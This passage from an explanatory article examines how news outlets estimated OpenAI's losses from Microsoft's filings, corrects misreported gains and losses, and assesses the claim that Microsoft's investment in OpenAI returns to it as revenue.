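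The Register, a British technology news site, put OpenAI's quarterly loss at $11.5 billion, and Windows Central repeated the figure. Heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* (2025) explains that the calculation divides $3.1 billion by 27%. The Wall Street Journal published an estimate of about $12 billion by Firoz Valliji, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* links that estimate to a $4.1 billion loss and a 32.5% stake.

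Valliji's inputs were better. The $3.1 billion in Microsoft's earnings release is an after-tax amount. A loss on OpenAI lowers Microsoft's tax expense, but that saving does not reduce OpenAI's own loss, so the calculation should start from the pre-tax loss of $4.1 billion. The 27% stake dates from the recapitalization in late October, about four weeks after the quarter ended.

The table shows the total OpenAI loss that each combination implies, based on Microsoft's more exact figures of $3.086 billion after tax and $4.061 billion before tax.

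| Microsoft's loss | Divided by 27% | Divided by 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| After tax | $11.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Before tax | $15.0 billion | $12.5 billion |

If the pre-tax loss is rounded to $4.1 billion, the bottom-right figure becomes $12.6 billion. The Register's estimate was within 10% of the corrected figure because its two errors nearly canceled out. Using the after-tax loss lowered the estimate by 24%, and using the later stake raised it by 20%.

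Even 32.5% is imperfect, because it leaves out investors who had joined OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Counting them would lower Microsoft's stake and raise the estimate, perhaps towards $15 billion.

A larger problem is that Microsoft may already have been using hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV), under which its share of a loss can differ widely from its ownership percentage. OpenAI lost about $8 billion that quarter if Microsoft's share of the loss was 50%, and about $16 billion if it was 25%. The $12.5 billion figure is a reasonable central guess only if Microsoft's share of the loss was close to its ownership percentage.

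The months in which OpenAI incurred the loss are also somewhat uncertain. According to Heise, The Register asked Microsoft whether the figures covered the quarter to September, and Microsoft confirmed that they belonged to the fiscal year that began on 1 July. Microsoft therefore recorded the loss in that fiscal year, but OpenAI may have incurred it earlier, because Microsoft's accounting policy allows a lag of up to three months.

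Heise noted that OpenAI, which could have confirmed or corrected the estimate, had not answered journalists' inquiries. The closest available check is a set of OpenAI projections that The Information, a technology publication, reported in October 2024. Li summarizes them as total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028, excluding stock compensation. A $12.5 billion loss in one quarter would be 28% of that six-year total. But the projections were a year old by then, and OpenAI's book loss would include stock compensation and perhaps other noncash costs. The comparison therefore doesn't disprove the estimate, but it is a reason not to read $12.5 billion as cash spent.

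Thurrott also accused Microsoft of trying to hide the loss, saying that the figure appeared nowhere in the earnings release. The release did omit the $4.1 billion figure, which Heise found on page 37 of the 10-Q. But it gave net income with and without OpenAI, so readers could see an after-tax loss of about $3.1 billion.

Thurrott's complaint about the earnings call is stronger. Hood, the chief financial officer, did not explain why OpenAI was losing so much more. Thurrott also faulted her for not telling the UBS analyst what to expect in later quarters, though she said on the same call that Microsoft's forecasts would exclude OpenAI.

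### The $600 million "markdown" in June 2026

OpenAI added $480 million to Microsoft's net income in April to June 2026, but several news organizations reported that it had reduced net income. Bort (2026) wrote in the TechCrunch article *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag* that Microsoft had marked down its OpenAI investment by about $600 million, reducing earnings by about 7 cents a share. The next day in China, IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026) also reported a $600 million write-down in its headline.

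Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* made a related error. It said Microsoft earned $4.81 a share and would have earned 7 cents less if it had included its OpenAI stake. The $4.81 already includes the stake, which raised earnings by 7 cents from $4.74.

The confusion probably comes from a table in Microsoft's earnings release. The table adjusts GAAP results to remove OpenAI's effect, so it shows a gain as a negative number, here $(480) million and $(0.07) a share. The loss for the same quarter of 2025 appears as a positive $1,575 million. Someone who takes the column heading, "Impact from OpenAI", literally will mistake the gain for a loss and the loss for a gain. Further down, Microsoft says that net gains from OpenAI increased net income and earnings per share.

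The $600 million is close to Microsoft's pre-tax gain on OpenAI for the quarter, but the reports described it as a loss. A reader who believed them would conclude that Microsoft earned $4.88 a share excluding OpenAI, which is 14 cents too high.

Bort correctly reported the full-year OpenAI gain as $5 billion, or 67 cents a share, but described the quarter's $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic as nearly as large. The $5 billion is after tax, while the $3.2 billion appears to be before tax, because a gain of that size taxed at 24% would add the 33 cents a share that the article gives for Anthropic. Before tax, the Anthropic gain was about half the OpenAI gain.

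Other reporters read the release correctly. Webrazzi's *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (2026), a Turkish report from 30 July, said that OpenAI contributed $480 million to Microsoft's net profit.

### Does Microsoft's money come back as revenue?

Some critics were more concerned with the flow of money between the two companies than with any single quarter. In *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (Om.co, May 2026), the technology writer Om Malik argued that Microsoft invests in OpenAI, OpenAI spends the money on Azure, and Microsoft records the spending as revenue. That revenue, he wrote, then helps Microsoft justify building more data centers. He added that Microsoft profits from OpenAI's rising valuation through gains in other income.

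Malik compared this with Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent money to new telephone companies in the late 1990s so that they could buy its products. Lucent recorded the loans as assets and the sales as revenue, and its earnings looked excellent until the customers ran out of money. By 2001 it had written off billions of dollars of these loans, and its share price eventually fell from $84 to less than $1.

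Malik acknowledged that the cases differ, since Microsoft holds an equity stake rather than a loan, and wrote that "nothing is improper". The accounting differs too, which weakens the comparison. Lucent's losses emerged when its customers failed, whereas the equity method had required Microsoft to record $10.3 billion of losses on OpenAI by September 2025, while OpenAI was still growing.

Malik was wrong to write that the stake "gets marked up to reflect the latest funding valuation", because the equity method does not work that way. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI valued the stake at about $135 billion. If Microsoft had raised the stake to that value in its accounts, the gain would have been well over $100 billion, but it reported a net gain of $7.6 billion after tax for that quarter.

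Malik's own figures on Om.co put Alphabet's gains on equity investments at $36.8 billion in January to March 2026, and Amazon's gains on Anthropic alone at $16.8 billion. Microsoft, by contrast, had a $14 million after-tax loss on OpenAI in the same months.

For the same reason, Malik was wrong to say that the dilution gain would reverse if OpenAI raised money at a flat or lower price. Under the ordinary rule, the gain depends on whether new investors pay more than book value, not on whether they pay more than the previous investors did. HLBV complicates the calculation but does not tie it to the last funding price. A lower valuation could still force Microsoft to write down the stake, but Microsoft carried it at no more than $12.0 billion in June 2026, so the stake's market value would have to fall by about 90% from $135 billion to drop below that amount.

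The comparison with Lucent fits better when applied to what OpenAI owes Microsoft for services. Microsoft would lose some of the $6.0 billion it was owed on 30 June 2026 if OpenAI could not pay. Microsoft would also need other customers for any data centers it had built for OpenAI's use if OpenAI cut back its plans. Om.co cites an estimate by Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, that OpenAI had promised more than $1.15 trillion to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon for infrastructure, against annualized revenue of about $25 billion.

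### What Microsoft disclosed about OpenAI as a customer

Malik also complained that Microsoft did not disclose how much of its AI revenue came from OpenAI, and tried to estimate it. Microsoft had said its AI business was generating sales at a rate of $37 billion a year. Malik estimated that $8 billion to $10 billion of this came from its Copilot assistants, mostly from 20 million business subscriptions at $30 a month. The rest, at least $27 billion, would be Azure services, with OpenAI as the largest customer.

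Microsoft's annual report, filed in July 2026, supports the conclusion about OpenAI's importance. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, about 7% of its total revenue. In the next quarter, July to September 2026, it recorded $10 billion, about 11% of the total, according to Bishop's report on the 10-Q. That was two-thirds more than the fiscal 2026 quarterly average of $6.0 billion.

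The annual figure led to a new criticism from Corden (2026), who described the concentration as a large risk in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. The percentage is plausible. Dividing the full year's $24.1 billion in OpenAI revenue by the AI business's annualized rate of $37 billion gives 65%. The true share for fiscal 2026 was probably higher, because the AI business was growing quickly and its full-year sales may well have been below $37 billion. But the calculation assumes that Microsoft counts all its OpenAI revenue as part of its AI business.

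Microsoft's funding of OpenAI can explain only part of the revenue it recorded from OpenAI, which limits the circular-money argument. Microsoft provided $11.9 billion in total from 2019 to June 2026. Even if OpenAI had saved all of that and spent it on Microsoft's services in fiscal 2026, at least $12.2 billion of that year's revenue from OpenAI would have had to come from other sources. Microsoft provided only about $0.3 billion in the last nine months of that fiscal year. Over the fifteen months to September 2026, it recorded $34.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, 2.6 times its full $13 billion commitment.

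Malik's description may better fit the years before September 2025, when Microsoft provided most of its money, possibly much of it as Azure credit. The 2026 10-K's paragraph on OpenAI gives no revenue figure for fiscal 2025 or earlier, so readers can't compare the two amounts for those years.

The money OpenAI now pays Microsoft may still come largely from investors, though mostly not from Microsoft itself. If PitchBook's figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue is right, OpenAI's bill from Microsoft in fiscal 2026 was about as large as its revenue from customers, so it would have needed other money for salaries, other suppliers and remaining costs. This inference depends on an outside estimate because Microsoft does not report how OpenAI pays its bills.

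The $24.1 billion also does not show how much profit Microsoft makes from OpenAI, because it combines two kinds of income that probably have very different costs. OpenAI pays Microsoft for services such as computing, which require expensive chips and electricity and which OpenAI reportedly buys at a discount, according to Om.co. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a fixed cap, according to the same article. These revenue-sharing payments should cost Microsoft much less to earn. Microsoft does not publish the split between the two.

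The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed in June equals a quarter of the year's revenue, or about three months of sales at the average rate. Because sales were rising, it probably covers less than three months at OpenAI's rate of spending by then. That could be ordinary billing, but Microsoft does not disclose in its note when the money is due or whether any of it is late.
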